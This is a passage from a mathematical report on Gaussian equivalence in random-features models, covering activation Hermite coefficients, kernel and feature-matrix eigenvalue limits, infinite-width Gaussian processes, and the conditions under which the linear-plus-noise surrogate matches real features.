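$$\mathbb E[h_k(u)h_l(v)]=\begin{cases}\rho^k & k=l\\ 0 & k\neq l\end{cases}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \kappa(\rho)=\sum_{k=0}^\infty\mu_k^2\,\rho^k .$$

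Two weighted sums with correlation 0.07 have quadratic parts with correlation 0.005 and cubic parts with correlation 0.0003.

### Coefficients of common activations

Since $\mu_k^2$ is the coefficient of $\rho^k$, the closed-form kernels give the constants without any further integration. For the ReLU,

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac1{2\pi}+\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\dots$$

The first two terms give $\mu_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and $\mu_1=\frac12$. The total at $\rho=1$ is $\frac12$, so $\mu_*^2=\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}-\frac14\approx0.091$. The quadratic term accounts for 0.080 of this residual.

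For the sign function the linear term of $\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho$ is $\frac2\pi\rho$, so $\mu_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$ and $\mu_*^2=1-\frac2\pi\approx0.363$. For $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ the linear term is $\rho/\pi$, which gives $\mu_1\approx0.564$ and $\mu_*^2=\frac13-\frac1\pi\approx0.015$.

The hyperbolic tangent has no closed-form kernel, but one numerical integral determines both constants. Price's theorem at $\rho=0$ gives $\mu_1^2=(\mathbb E[\sigma'(G)])^2$. The derivative of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, so $\mu_1=1-\mathbb E[\tanh^2(G)]$. The integral $\mathbb E[\tanh^2(G)]$ is about 0.394, so $\mu_1\approx 0.606$.

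| Activation | $\mu_0$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_*^2$ | Linear share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 73% |
| GELU | 0.282 | 0.500 | 0.096 | 72% |
| Sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.363 | 64% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.027 | 93% |
| $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ | 0 | 0.564 | 0.015 | 95% |
| Absolute value | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 | 0% |

The last column is $\mu_1^2/(\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2)$. An erf feature is almost linear at this input scale. The absolute value has no linear part, so its surrogate is a constant plus noise, independent of the input.

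### Nearly perpendicular weights

Let the rows $w_i$ of $W$ be independent random unit vectors. By symmetry, we can rotate the coordinates so that $w_i$ is the first axis, and then $w_i\cdot w_j$ is the first coordinate of $w_j$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w_j$ sum to 1, so each square has mean $1/d$, and $w_i\cdot w_j$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size.

On the diagonal of $WW^\top$ the correlation is 1 and every power of it is 1. Off the diagonal the powers shrink quickly, and the kernel is close to $\mu_0^2+\mu_1^2\rho$. For the ReLU at $\rho=0.5$ this linear formula gives 0.284 against the true 0.304. At $\rho=0.05$, a more typical overlap for $d=200$, the gap is about 0.0002. At $\rho=1$ the linear formula gives 0.409 against 0.5, and the missing 0.091 is exactly $\mu_*^2$. Adding it back on the diagonal gives

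$$\kappa(WW^\top)\approx\mu_0^2\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\mu_1^2\,WW^\top+\mu_*^2 I .$$

There is also a geometric way to see why the quadratic parts of the features decouple. Expanding the square in $h_2(w\cdot x)$ gives

$$h_2(w\cdot x)=\sum_{i}w_i^2\,h_2(x_i)+\sqrt2\sum_{i<i'}w_iw_{i'}\,x_ix_{i'} .$$

The quadratic part of a feature is a weighted sum of the $d(d+1)/2$ functions $h_2(x_i)$ and $x_ix_{i'}$, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The weights form a unit vector that depends on $w$. At $d=200$, the linear weight vectors of a thousand features lie in a space of 200 dimensions, so they must overlap substantially. The quadratic weight vectors lie in 20,100 dimensions and the cubic ones in 1,353,400, where a thousand vectors can easily be nearly perpendicular. The quadratic weight vectors must overlap substantially only when $p$ grows like $d^2$.

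### When small errors add up

A gap of 0.0002 per entry can still matter, because a matrix with $p=1000$ rows has a million entries. For a projection $\theta\cdot z$, the relevant measure is the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix in absolute value, because the error in the projection's variance is at most this absolute value times $\|\theta\|^2$.

Small errors in the entries of a matrix can produce a large eigenvalue when they have a common sign or some other shared pattern. For example, if every entry of a $1000\times1000$ error matrix is 0.005, the all-ones direction has eigenvalue $1000\times0.005=5$. If the entries have independent random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the largest eigenvalue is only about $2\times0.005\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$.

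The cubic and higher terms contribute at most $\mu_*^2|\rho|^3$ in absolute value to each off-diagonal entry. The squares of $|\rho|^3$ sum to about $15p^2/d^3$ over these entries, which tends to zero as $d$ grows with $p/d$ fixed. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix is at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the largest eigenvalue of this off-diagonal part also tends to zero, whatever the signs of its entries.

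The quadratic term needs more care because $\rho^2$ is never negative. Its mean, $1/d$, adds $(\mu_2^2/d)\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ to the covariance, which is a single spike of height $\mu_2^2\,p/d$. For the ReLU with $d=200$ and $p=1000$, the height is about 0.4. The spike arises because inputs differ slightly in length, and the quadratic parts of all the features tend to rise together when $x$ is longer than usual. The term $\mu_0^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ already has an eigenvalue of 159 in the same direction, so the spike amounts to a tiny change in $\mu_0^2$. Centring the features leaves the spike visible, but it affects only one direction out of a thousand. Odd activations have $\mu_2=0$ and therefore no such spike.

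After the mean is subtracted, the entries of the quadratic term fluctuate by about $\sqrt2/d$ with no common sign. They shift any eigenvalue by an amount of order $\mu_2^2\sqrt p/d$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ under proportional scaling. For the ReLU at $d=200$ and $p=1000$, the shift is about 0.04. This is small compared with the largest eigenvalue of the linear part, which is about 2.6, but not compared with $\mu_*^2=0.091$. At this size the approximation is therefore accurate for the large eigenvalues but rather rough for the 800 smallest. It sets them all to 0.091, while in the exact covariance matrix they range from roughly 0.06 to 0.13.

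### The surrogate and its noise coefficient

The surrogate introduced earlier, $\tilde z=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Wx+\mu_*\,\xi$, has exactly these approximate second moments. The coefficient of $\xi$ must be $\mu_*$ because the covariance of $\mu_*\xi$ is $\mu_*^2I$. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has $\mu_*^2$ instead in its formula for proportional scaling. This is a misprint, as both the covariance just above it and the corresponding formula for quadratic scaling show. Using the misprinted coefficient in code would reduce the noise variance for the ReLU from 0.091 to 0.008.

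The surrogate's noise is also independent of the label, although the nonlinear part of a real feature is not. Suppose the label is $f(u\cdot x)$, where $f$ has Hermite coefficients $f_k$. By the same rule for correlated Gaussians, with $u$ in place of the second weight vector, the degree-$k$ parts of feature $j$ and of the label have covariance $\mu_kf_k(w_j\cdot u)^k$. The sum of the squared covariances over all $p$ features is about $\mu_1^2f_1^2\,p/d$ for $k=1$, which stays finite, and about $3\mu_2^2f_2^2\,p/d^2$ for $k=2$, which tends to zero. Even with all its features combined, the model can therefore learn almost nothing about the quadratic part of the label.

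### Eigenvalues of kernel matrices

The linear approximation of a kernel matrix is older than the work on neural networks. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied matrices whose entries are a smooth function $f$ of the inner product between two high-dimensional data vectors, with the number of vectors proportional to their dimension. His theorem covers vectors with correlated coordinates. When the coordinates are uncorrelated and the vectors are scaled to length about 1, it says that the matrix differs from

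$$\Big(f(0)+\frac{f''(0)}{2d}\Big)\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+f'(0)\,AA^\top+\big[f(1)-f(0)-f'(0)\big]I$$

by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue tends to zero, where the rows of $A$ are the vectors. If we put $f=\kappa$ and let weight vectors play the part of the data, the three coefficients become $\mu_0^2+\mu_2^2/d$, $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_*^2$. The theorem thus contains the linear-plus-noise covariance, including its spike.

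El Karoui's proof expands $f$ in a Taylor series in every entry. With so many expansions, the second-order term cannot be assumed negligible. Even after he subtracts its mean, the sum of its squared entries does not vanish, so the simple bound he uses for the cubic terms fails. He shows instead that the sum of the fourth powers of its eigenvalues tends to zero, so the largest eigenvalue does too. It follows that each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix has the same limit as its counterpart in the approximation, and that eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest also agree.

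The quadratic term can carry useful information when the data fall into groups. Liao and Couillet approximated the feature kernel for data drawn from several Gaussian classes and obtained a linear term, a multiple of the identity and a low-rank quadratic term that depends on how the classes' covariances differ. Activations such as sign and erf drop the quadratic term, so they can separate classes with different means but not classes that differ only in covariance. The absolute value drops the linear term, so it can separate classes with different covariances but not classes that differ only in mean. In their experiments, the ReLU, which keeps both terms, separated two groups with a common mean and different covariances, while erf did not.

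### Eigenvalues of feature matrices

The covariance matrix describes the features over infinitely many inputs. With $n$ proportional to $p$, the relevant object is the sample matrix $Z^\top Z/n$, where the rows of $Z$ are the features of the $n$ examples. In 2017 Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, found the limiting distribution of its eigenvalues for Gaussian weights and inputs and an activation with mean zero. They computed the average trace of every power of the matrix and summed the results into a function $P(t)$. In the notation used here, with $P_n=1+(P-1)\,d/n$ and $P_p=1+(P-1)\,d/p$, it satisfies

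$$P=1+\mu_*^2\,tP_nP_p+\frac{\mu_1^2\,tP_nP_p}{1-\mu_1^2\,tP_nP_p}.$$

This is a quartic equation for $P$, and the distribution of eigenvalues follows from its solution. The activation enters only through $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_*^2$. As an example, the average squared eigenvalue comes out as

$$(\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2)^2\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)+\mu_1^4\,\frac pd ,$$

and the linear-plus-noise surrogate gives the same value. The last term comes from the overlaps between weight vectors and contains no $\mu_*$.

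If $\mu_*=0$, the activation is linear and the features are a product of two Gaussian matrices. If $\mu_1=0$, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the sample covariance of pure noise. For a ReLU shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, Pennington and Worah report a squared linear coefficient of 0.733, which matches the 73 percent in the table above.

One of their experiments tests whether anything about the activation matters besides the ratio $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$. They trained output weights by ridge regression to memorise random targets, using a different random activation with a chosen ratio in each simulation. The training losses matched the theoretical curve for that ratio. With the ridge penalty fixed relative to the features' variance, a larger ratio gave a lower training loss. Purely linear features span at most $d$ dimensions however many there are, and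 the noise part supplies the extra dimensions needed to memorise more than $d$ examples.

Pennington and Worah calculated the limiting distribution without using a surrogate. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, credits Sandrine Péché with identifying it in 2019 as the limiting distribution of a linear matrix plus independent Gaussian noise. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, prove a more general result, in which the feature matrix is spectrally equivalent to the sum of a linear matrix, an independent noise matrix and an explicit correction of rank 2.

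### Adding biases

Practical networks usually add a bias $b_j$, the same for every input, which makes the feature $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$. Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, rederived the quartic equation by a different route and extended it to random Gaussian biases. Each bias gives its feature a different mean, and these means produce one outlying eigenvalue, approximately $p$ times the average squared mean. The same equation describes the remaining eigenvalues once $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_*^2$ are averaged over the biases.

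A formula that contains only averages must be approximate when the biases are large. Suppose $n$ and $d$ are both much larger than $p$, so that sampling error and overlaps are negligible. Apart from the outlier, the eigenvalues must then approach the variances of the individual features. These variances depend on the bias, because a tanh unit with a large bias sits on the flat part of its curve and its output hardly varies. The formula instead predicts the same eigenvalue for every feature. In Piccolo and Schröder's simulations, the biases had standard deviation 0.25 or 0.5, against 1 for the weighted sums, and the formula matched the histograms closely.

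Random biases also prevent the features from being pure noise. An even activation such as the absolute value has $\mu_1=0$, but $|t+b|$ is not even in $t$ and has a linear part. Piccolo and Schröder show that with random biases every activation except a constant has a positive averaged $\mu_1^2$. This rules out a proposal by Pennington and Worah, who had found that activations with $\mu_1=0$ keep the eigenvalue distribution unchanged from layer to layer and suggested that this might speed up training.

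### Complex-valued features

Some networks for signals such as radio waves or medical images use complex numbers, and for them a single linear coefficient is not enough. Taking the real part of a complex number $h$ gives $\frac12h+\frac12\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the complex conjugate, and no multiple of $h$ alone can reproduce this. Kanazawa's surrogate for a matrix $H$ of complex weighted sums therefore has two linear terms:

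$$f(H)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+c_1H+c_2\overline H+Z .$$

Here $f$ is the complex activation, $\mu$ is its mean, $Z$ is independent Gaussian noise, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the coefficients of the best linear approximation of $f(h)$ by $h$ and $\bar h$. The variance alone doesn't determine the distribution of the noise, because its real and imaginary parts can have different variances or be correlated. Kanazawa therefore also matches the average of its square, $\mathbb E[Z_{ij}^2]$, which is zero when the noise has no preferred direction in the complex plane. The surrogate depends on the activation through nine real numbers, compared with three in the real case. When everything is real, $H$ and $\overline H$ coincide, the two coefficients combine into $\mu_1$, and the formula reduces to the usual surrogate.

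Common activations are often simpler. For example, applying a ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts gives $c_1=\frac12$ and $c_2=0$. For a complex activation with real outputs, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are either both zero or both nonzero, and the resulting eigenvalue distribution generally satisfies an equation of degree six.

Kanazawa proves that the feature matrix and the surrogate have the same limiting eigenvalue distribution if either the inputs or the weights have no preferred direction in the complex plane. His simulations also agree with the surrogate in several cases that don't meet this condition. The surrogate is only conjectured to give the right training and test errors for complex features. Hu and Lu point out that even for real features, the errors are simple functions of the feature matrix's singular values and vectors only in ridge regression.

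## What can be Gaussian, and what can be equivalent

A result about Gaussian features has to specify which quantity it covers, because two feature matrices can share their eigenvalues and still produce models with different errors. It also has to specify the source of randomness, because Gaussian equivalence is easy to confuse with the infinite-width limit, which uses the same kernels but averages over weights and not over inputs.

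### One kernel, two kinds of randomness

Take a two-layer network just after random initialisation, with output

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{j=1}^p a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The output weights $a_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries of each $w_j$ are independent Gaussians of variance $1/d$, so the length of $w_j$ is close to 1. For two fixed inputs $x$ and $x'$ and random weights, the pair $(f(x),f(x'))$ is a sum of $p$ independent contributions, one per hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $p$ grows. The same argument works for any finite set of inputs, so in the limit $f$ is a Gaussian process indexed by the input.

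Neal (1994) found this limit while studying Bayesian networks, which start from a probability distribution over weights and update it on data. A distribution over weights means little by itself, and what matters is the distribution over functions that it implies. Since that distribution has a sensible limit, a Bayesian has no need to keep the network small to avoid overfitting. The kernel of the limiting process is on the left below, and the covariance kernel of random features is on the right:

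$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_w[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')],\qquad \kappa(w\cdot w')=\mathbb E_x[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)].$$

The activation receives two standard Gaussians with a known correlation whether we fix two inputs and draw one random weight vector, or fix two weight vectors and draw one random input. The correlation is $x\cdot x'/d$ in the first case (for inputs of length $\sqrt d$) and $w\cdot w'$ in the second. Therefore $K(x,x')=\kappa(x\cdot x'/d)$, and one table of kernels covers both cases.

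Neither integral needs a wide network. Width matters for the shape of the distribution of $f$, and even there its role is limited. If the $a_j$ are Gaussian and we hold the first layer fixed, $f$ is a weighted sum of Gaussians and so is exactly Gaussian at any $p$, with covariance

$$\hat K(x,x')=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x').$$

This covariance varies with the draw of the first layer and converges to $K$ as $p$ grows. For a ReLU network at a single input, the covariance's standard deviation is about 22 percent of its mean at $p=100$ and 7 percent at $p=1000$. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) uses the same structure for a broad class of architectures. Each layer is Gaussian given the earlier ones, and a law of large numbers for the kernel controls the remaining error. Williams expected the error to shrink like $1/\sqrt p$. In his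 simulations, a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the Gaussian process, though ten were sometimes enough.

Those simulations used networks with a single input. The infinite-width limit still holds for such networks, but Gaussian equivalence would be meaningless. In one dimension every unit-length weight is $+1$ or $-1$, so most hidden units are exact copies of one another, yet the surrogate would give each copy its own independent noise.

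The two limits also differ in the number of training examples. The infinite-width theorems fix a finite set of inputs and then let $p$ grow, so the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $\hat K(x_i,x_k)$ converges to the one with entries $K(x_i,x_k)$. Under proportional scaling, where $n$ grows with $p$, it does not converge. If $p<n$, the matrix built from $\hat K$ has rank at most $p$, so some of its eigenvalues are zero, whereas the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from $K$ stays near $\mu_*^2$ or above. The double-descent peak at $p=n$ does not appear in the infinite-width limit because $p/n$ is already infinite there.

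### Deeper networks and other weight distributions

The argument for one hidden layer extends to several, but the proof is harder because, in a finite network, the inputs to the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian and the units within a layer are only approximately independent. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this difficulty by sending the layer widths to infinity one after another, so that each layer receives an exact Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) lets all the widths grow together. Its theorem requires Gaussian weights and an activation that grows no faster than linearly, which allows ReLU but rules out an exponential. The theorem covers the joint distribution of outputs at any finite or countable set of inputs, but not properties of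 the output function such as continuity.

Lee and colleagues trained networks by gradient methods on two image-recognition data sets and found that the networks' accuracy approached that of the limiting Gaussian process as the layers widened. Matthews and colleagues compared finite Bayesian networks with the limiting Gaussian processes on six data sets and found close agreement on five.

Gaussian weights are convenient but mostly unnecessary, because the central limit theorem only needs many independent terms of finite variance. Neal noted that weights with heavy-tailed stable distributions lead to quite different limits. The first layer is another exception, because each weighted sum $w\cdot x$ has $d$ terms and $d$ stays fixed while the widths grow, so a non-Gaussian sum stays non-Gaussian. For example, suppose the first-layer weights are $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with random signs and the only nonzero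 coordinate of $x$ is $\sqrt d$. Then $w\cdot x=\pm1$, and the average squared output of a tanh unit is 0.58, compared with 0.39 for Gaussian weights.

Three papers from 2026 work out what holds for general weights:

- Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the first layer Gaussian and allow later weights any distribution with mean zero, the right variance and a finite third moment. They bound the 2-Wasserstein distance between the output at one input and its Gaussian limit. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square gap that one can achieve by pairing draws from the two distributions. For $L$ hidden layers of widths $p_1,\dots,p_L$ the bound is a constant times
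$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_L}}+\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac1{\sqrt{p_k}}\Big)^{1/4}.$$
With one hidden layer this is $1/\sqrt p$. With several layers of equal width $p$ it works out to $p^{-1/8}$, although the paper's introduction gives about $p^{-1/4}$. The activation must be bounded and smooth, which admits tanh and excludes the ReLU.
- *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) covers all Lipschitz activations, including the ReLU, for weights with enough finite moments and Gaussian biases. At a single input the distance to the limit is of order $1/\sqrt p$, both in total variation and in Wasserstein distance. The limit also survives if the depth grows with the width, up to order $(\log_2 p)^{1/3}$, which is about 2 at $p=1000$.
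- Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, treat convolutional networks without biases as the number of channels in each hidden layer grows. From the second layer on, any fixed number of channels converges to independent copies of a Gaussian process. For activations of linear growth, slightly more than two finite moments of the weights suffice at finitely many inputs. Convergence as random continuous functions requires more finite moments than the input has entries, so more than 784 for a $28\times28$ greyscale image. The limiting kernel still depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights.

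These theorems describe untrained networks, with no training set or fitted output weights, so none of them is a Gaussian equivalence in the sense used here, despite the title of the last paper.

Randomness over the weights and randomness over the inputs give nearly the same Gaussian in one case, when $\theta$ is fixed with no entry much larger than the rest and the activation is odd. Over random draws of $W$, the projection $\theta\cdot\sigma(Wx)$ is then nearly Gaussian, with the same variance at every input of length $\sqrt d$. Two independent high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their projections are nearly independent. The projections at thousands of inputs therefore behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, even though they all use the same $W$, and their histogram has nearly that Gaussian's shape. Goldt and colleagues note that this argument requires $W$ to be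 drawn independently of everything else. They wanted a theorem for pre-trained weights, so they needed a different proof.

### Six things the features and the surrogate can share

When $W$ is fixed and $x$ is random, "equivalent" can refer to any of the properties below. As before, $z$ denotes the features, $\tilde z$ the surrogate, and $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ the corresponding matrices for $n$ training examples.

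| Sense | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Equal covariance | The covariance matrices of $z$ and $\tilde z$ differ by a matrix whose eigenvalues all tend to zero |
| Equal spectrum | The eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z/n$ and $\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z/n$ have the same limiting distribution |
| Gaussian projections | For a given $\theta$, the pair $(\theta\cdot z,\,u\cdot x)$ approaches a Gaussian pair with the covariance of $(\theta\cdot\tilde z,\,u\cdot x)$ |
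| Equal training error | The minimum of the penalised training objective has the same limit |
| Equal test error | The two separately fitted models have the same limiting error on new data |
| Gaussian fitted weights | Over random training sets, $\hat\theta$ behaves like a Gaussian vector |

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, with later entries describing more of what training produces. A later entry does not necessarily imply the earlier ones, and neighbouring entries are not equivalent.

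Two data distributions with the same covariance can give sample covariance matrices with different spectra. Suppose $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and we multiply it by an independent random factor that is 0 half of the time and $\sqrt2$ otherwise. The covariance is unchanged, but about half of the training examples are now zero. With $n=1000$ and $p=800$, the sample covariance matrix has 800 nonzero eigenvalues for $g$ but only about 500 for the modified vector. Random features with Gaussian inputs do not have this problem, because the length of a high-dimensional feature vector hardly varies.

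Matching the covariance exactly is still useful as a step in a proof. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025) first replaces the features with Gaussian vectors of exactly the same covariance, then replaces those with the linear-plus-noise surrogate. The second replacement doesn't change the limiting test error because, once the features are Gaussian, that error depends continuously on the covariance.

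Gaussian projections determine the test error of a single fixed $\theta$. For an odd activation, write $v$ for the variance of $\theta\cdot z$ and $c$ for its covariance with $u\cdot x$. If the label is $f(u\cdot x)$, the mean squared error tends to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(f(G_1)-c\,G_1-\sqrt{v-c^2}\,G_2\big)^2\Big],$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. Training complicates this because the features and the surrogate lead to two different weight vectors. Hu and Lu therefore had to show that both vectors have the same $v$ and the same $c$ in the limit. The vectors may disagree in every other respect without affecting the test error.

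Equal training error does not imply equal test error either. The training error is the minimum value of the objective, while the test error depends on where that minimum occurs, and two objectives can have the same minimum value at points with different $v$ and $c$.

The literature uses "universality" for several of these properties, and *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings. Performance universality holds if measures such as prediction risk or classification error keep the same limit when Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance replace the data. Score universality holds if the fitted model's output on a fresh example, $\hat\theta\cdot z$ in this report's notation, has a Gaussian limit, which is the Gaussian-projection property at the trained weights.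 Minimizer universality holds if the fitted vector $\hat\theta$ is itself asymptotically Gaussian.

Minimizer universality describes all $p$ fitted weights, but it does not imply equal test error, because it compares $\hat\theta$ with a Gaussian vector that has $\hat\theta$'s own mean and covariance, which could differ from those of the weights fitted to the surrogate. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume minimizer universality without proving it. They believe it because the gradient of the training objective is zero at the minimum, so $\hat\theta$ is approximately an average over many weakly dependent examples. They know of no counterexample when $n$ and $p$ are proportional. Performance universality can also hold without score universality, for example with squared loss and a linear target.

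### A readout that uses one feature

The projection of the features onto $\theta$ cannot be Gaussian for every $\theta$. If the only nonzero entry of $\theta$ is $\theta_1=1$, the projection is $\sigma(w_1\cdot x)$, which does not become Gaussian in any limit. For example, a tanh feature always lies between $-1$ and 1, whereas its Gaussian surrogate falls outside that interval 11 percent of the time. Goldt and colleagues exclude this $\theta$ by requiring every entry to be at most of order $1/\sqrt p$, and Hu and Lu prove that the fitted weights satisfy a slightly looser version of the same bound.

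Training can also produce this readout if the target favours it. Suppose the label is $\tanh(w_1\cdot x)$, so that the hidden direction $u$ coincides with one row of $W$, and we fit the output weights by least squares with $n>p$ and no penalty. The first feature equals the label on every example, so the fit puts weight 1 on it and 0 on the rest, and the test error is zero. The surrogate features contain only a linear function of $x$ and independent noise, so no weighted sum of them can predict the nonlinear part of the label, and their test error is at least $\mu_*^2\approx0.027$. With ReLU in place of tanh, the gap is at least 0.091, or 27 percent of the label's variance. Hu and Lu's proof avoids this case by considering only matrices $W$ whose rows are all nearly perpendicular to $u$, as random rows are with overwhelming probability.

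### Recovering the input from the features

Take tanh features with $p\ge d$. The hyperbolic tangent is invertible, so applying its inverse to each entry of $z$ gives $Wx$ exactly. The matrix $W$ has rank $d$, and therefore

$$x=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top\operatorname{artanh}(z).$$

Nothing about the input is lost. From the surrogate $\tilde z=\mu_1Wx+\mu_*\xi$ no method can recover $x$ exactly, because the noise is independent of it. Since $x$ and $\tilde z$ are jointly Gaussian, the best possible estimate is linear, and its mean squared error per coordinate is

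$$\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\Big(I+\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_*^2}\,W^\top W\Big)^{-1}.$$

For tanh and large $d$ this is about 0.24 when $p=d$ and 0.018 when $p=5d$, relative to a variance of 1.

The error of the best linear decoder depends only on the covariance of the features and their covariance with the input. Both are the same for the tanh features and the surrogate in the limit, so a linear decoder applied to the real features also has an error of 0.24 at $p=d$. The real features also contain the information this decoder misses, but only a nonlinear decoder can extract it. Gaussian equivalence therefore concerns linear readouts. If we train a second nonlinear layer on top of $z$, the surrogate may no longer predict its error.

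The ReLU discards the magnitude of each negative weighted sum, but the input can still be recovered from somewhat more than $2d$ features. About half of the units are active on any given input, each active unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and $d$ such sums are enough to solve for $x$.

### Features that are never negative

A ReLU feature is never negative, but a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is negative 25 percent of the time. A surrogate vector with $p=1000$ therefore has about 250 negative entries.

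The Gaussian surrogate can take negative values where the real features cannot, but this makes almost no difference to a projection that spreads its weight over all the features. Suppose $d=200$, $p=1000$ and every output weight equals $1/\sqrt p$. The projection of the real features can never be negative. The surrogate's projection has mean $\mu_0\sqrt p\approx12.6$ and a standard deviation below 1, so zero lies more than ten standard deviations from its mean. If the weights have mixed signs, the projections of both kinds of features take both signs.

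The same contrast appears when a classifier is trained to distinguish real ReLU vectors from surrogate ones. Least squares with an intercept can't separate them, however many examples it is trained on, because the two groups have the same mean, which makes the best output weights zero. But real ReLU vectors have no negative values, so checking the sign of a single feature identifies a quarter of the surrogates, and checking all 1000 features identifies nearly all of them.

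## When a weighted sum of features is close to Gaussian

We saw that if $\theta\cdot z$, which gives the prediction, and $u\cdot x$, which gives the label, are jointly Gaussian, then a few second moments determine the test error of a fixed $\theta$. The central step in proving Gaussian equivalence is therefore a central limit theorem for $\theta\cdot z$. The ordinary theorem requires independent terms, so it does not apply here, where all $p$ features are functions of the same $d$ numbers.

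### The overlaps Q, R and T

Goldt and colleagues allow several projections $\lambda^k=\theta^k\cdot z$ and several hidden directions, with $\nu^m=u^m\cdot x$. This covers a small neural network that takes the features as its input. Physicists call the second moments of these variables overlaps. For Gaussian inputs and an activation with mean zero they are

$$Q^{kl}=\mathbb E[\lambda^k\lambda^l]=(\theta^k)^\top\kappa(WW^\top)\,\theta^l,\qquad R^{km}=\mathbb E[\lambda^k\nu^m]=\mu_1(\theta^k)^\top Wu^m,\qquad T^{mn}=\mathbb E[\nu^m\nu^n]=u^m\cdot u^n .$$

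Two projections and two hidden directions have ten different overlaps, no matter how large $d$ and $p$ are. If the activation has a nonzero mean, the list also includes the means of the projections.

With one projection and one direction, the squared error on a linear target is $T-2R+Q$. This formula holds without any Gaussian assumption, since a square expands into second moments. Classification does need the assumption. If the label is the sign of $u\cdot x$ and the prediction is the sign of $\theta\cdot z$, the two Gaussians have opposite signs with probability

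$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{R}{\sqrt{QT}},$$

so a correlation of 0.9 gives an error rate of 14 percent.

Goldt and colleagues also used the overlaps to follow a small network during training. Each gradient step uses a new example, so the current weights are independent of it and the central limit theorem applies. Saad and Solla had obtained closed equations for the overlaps when the inputs are independent Gaussians. When the features are correlated, the weights change at different speeds along high-variance and low-variance directions, so the equations track how each overlap is distributed over the eigenvalues of the feature covariance.

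### The Gaussian Equivalence Theorem

As *Conditional Central Limit Theorems for Gaussian Projections* (2016) notes, Sudakov showed that under mild conditions most one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional vector are close to Gaussian, even if its entries depend on one another. "Most" here refers to a direction drawn at random, independently of the vector. Trained output weights are not drawn this way, so one needs a condition that can be checked for a given $\theta$.

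Goldt and colleagues define the distance between two distributions on the line as the largest difference between the averages of $f$, over all functions $f$ whose second and third derivatives never exceed 1 in size. For two Gaussians with equal means, this distance is half the difference of their variances. For the joint distribution of the $\lambda^k$ and $\nu^m$, they take the largest such distance over all weighted sums of these variables with a weight vector of length at most 1. This distance is denoted $d_{\mathrm{MS}}$.

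The theorem assumes that the rows of $W$ have unit length and that every entry of $\theta^k$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt p$. The activation must be three times differentiable, and for a standard Gaussian $G$ the averages of $\sigma(G)^4$, $\sigma'(G)^2$ and $\sigma''(G)^2$ must be bounded. The theorem also allows a Lipschitz activation such as the ReLU, but the rate is then slower.

Write $C=WW^\top$ for the matrix of weight overlaps $\rho_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j$, $\tilde C=C-I$ for the same matrix with a zero diagonal, and $\circ$ for the entrywise product. Define

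$$M_1=\frac1{\sqrt p}\left(\mu_1^2\,\tilde C^2+\mu_2^2\,\tilde C^2\circ C\right),\qquad M_2=\mu_2^2\,(\tilde C\circ\tilde C)^2+\mu_3^2\,(\tilde C\circ\tilde C)^2\circ C .$$

Let $\Theta$ be the matrix with rows $\theta^k$ and $U$ the matrix with rows $u^m$. If $P$ is the joint distribution of the projections and $\hat P$ the Gaussian with the same first and second moments, then

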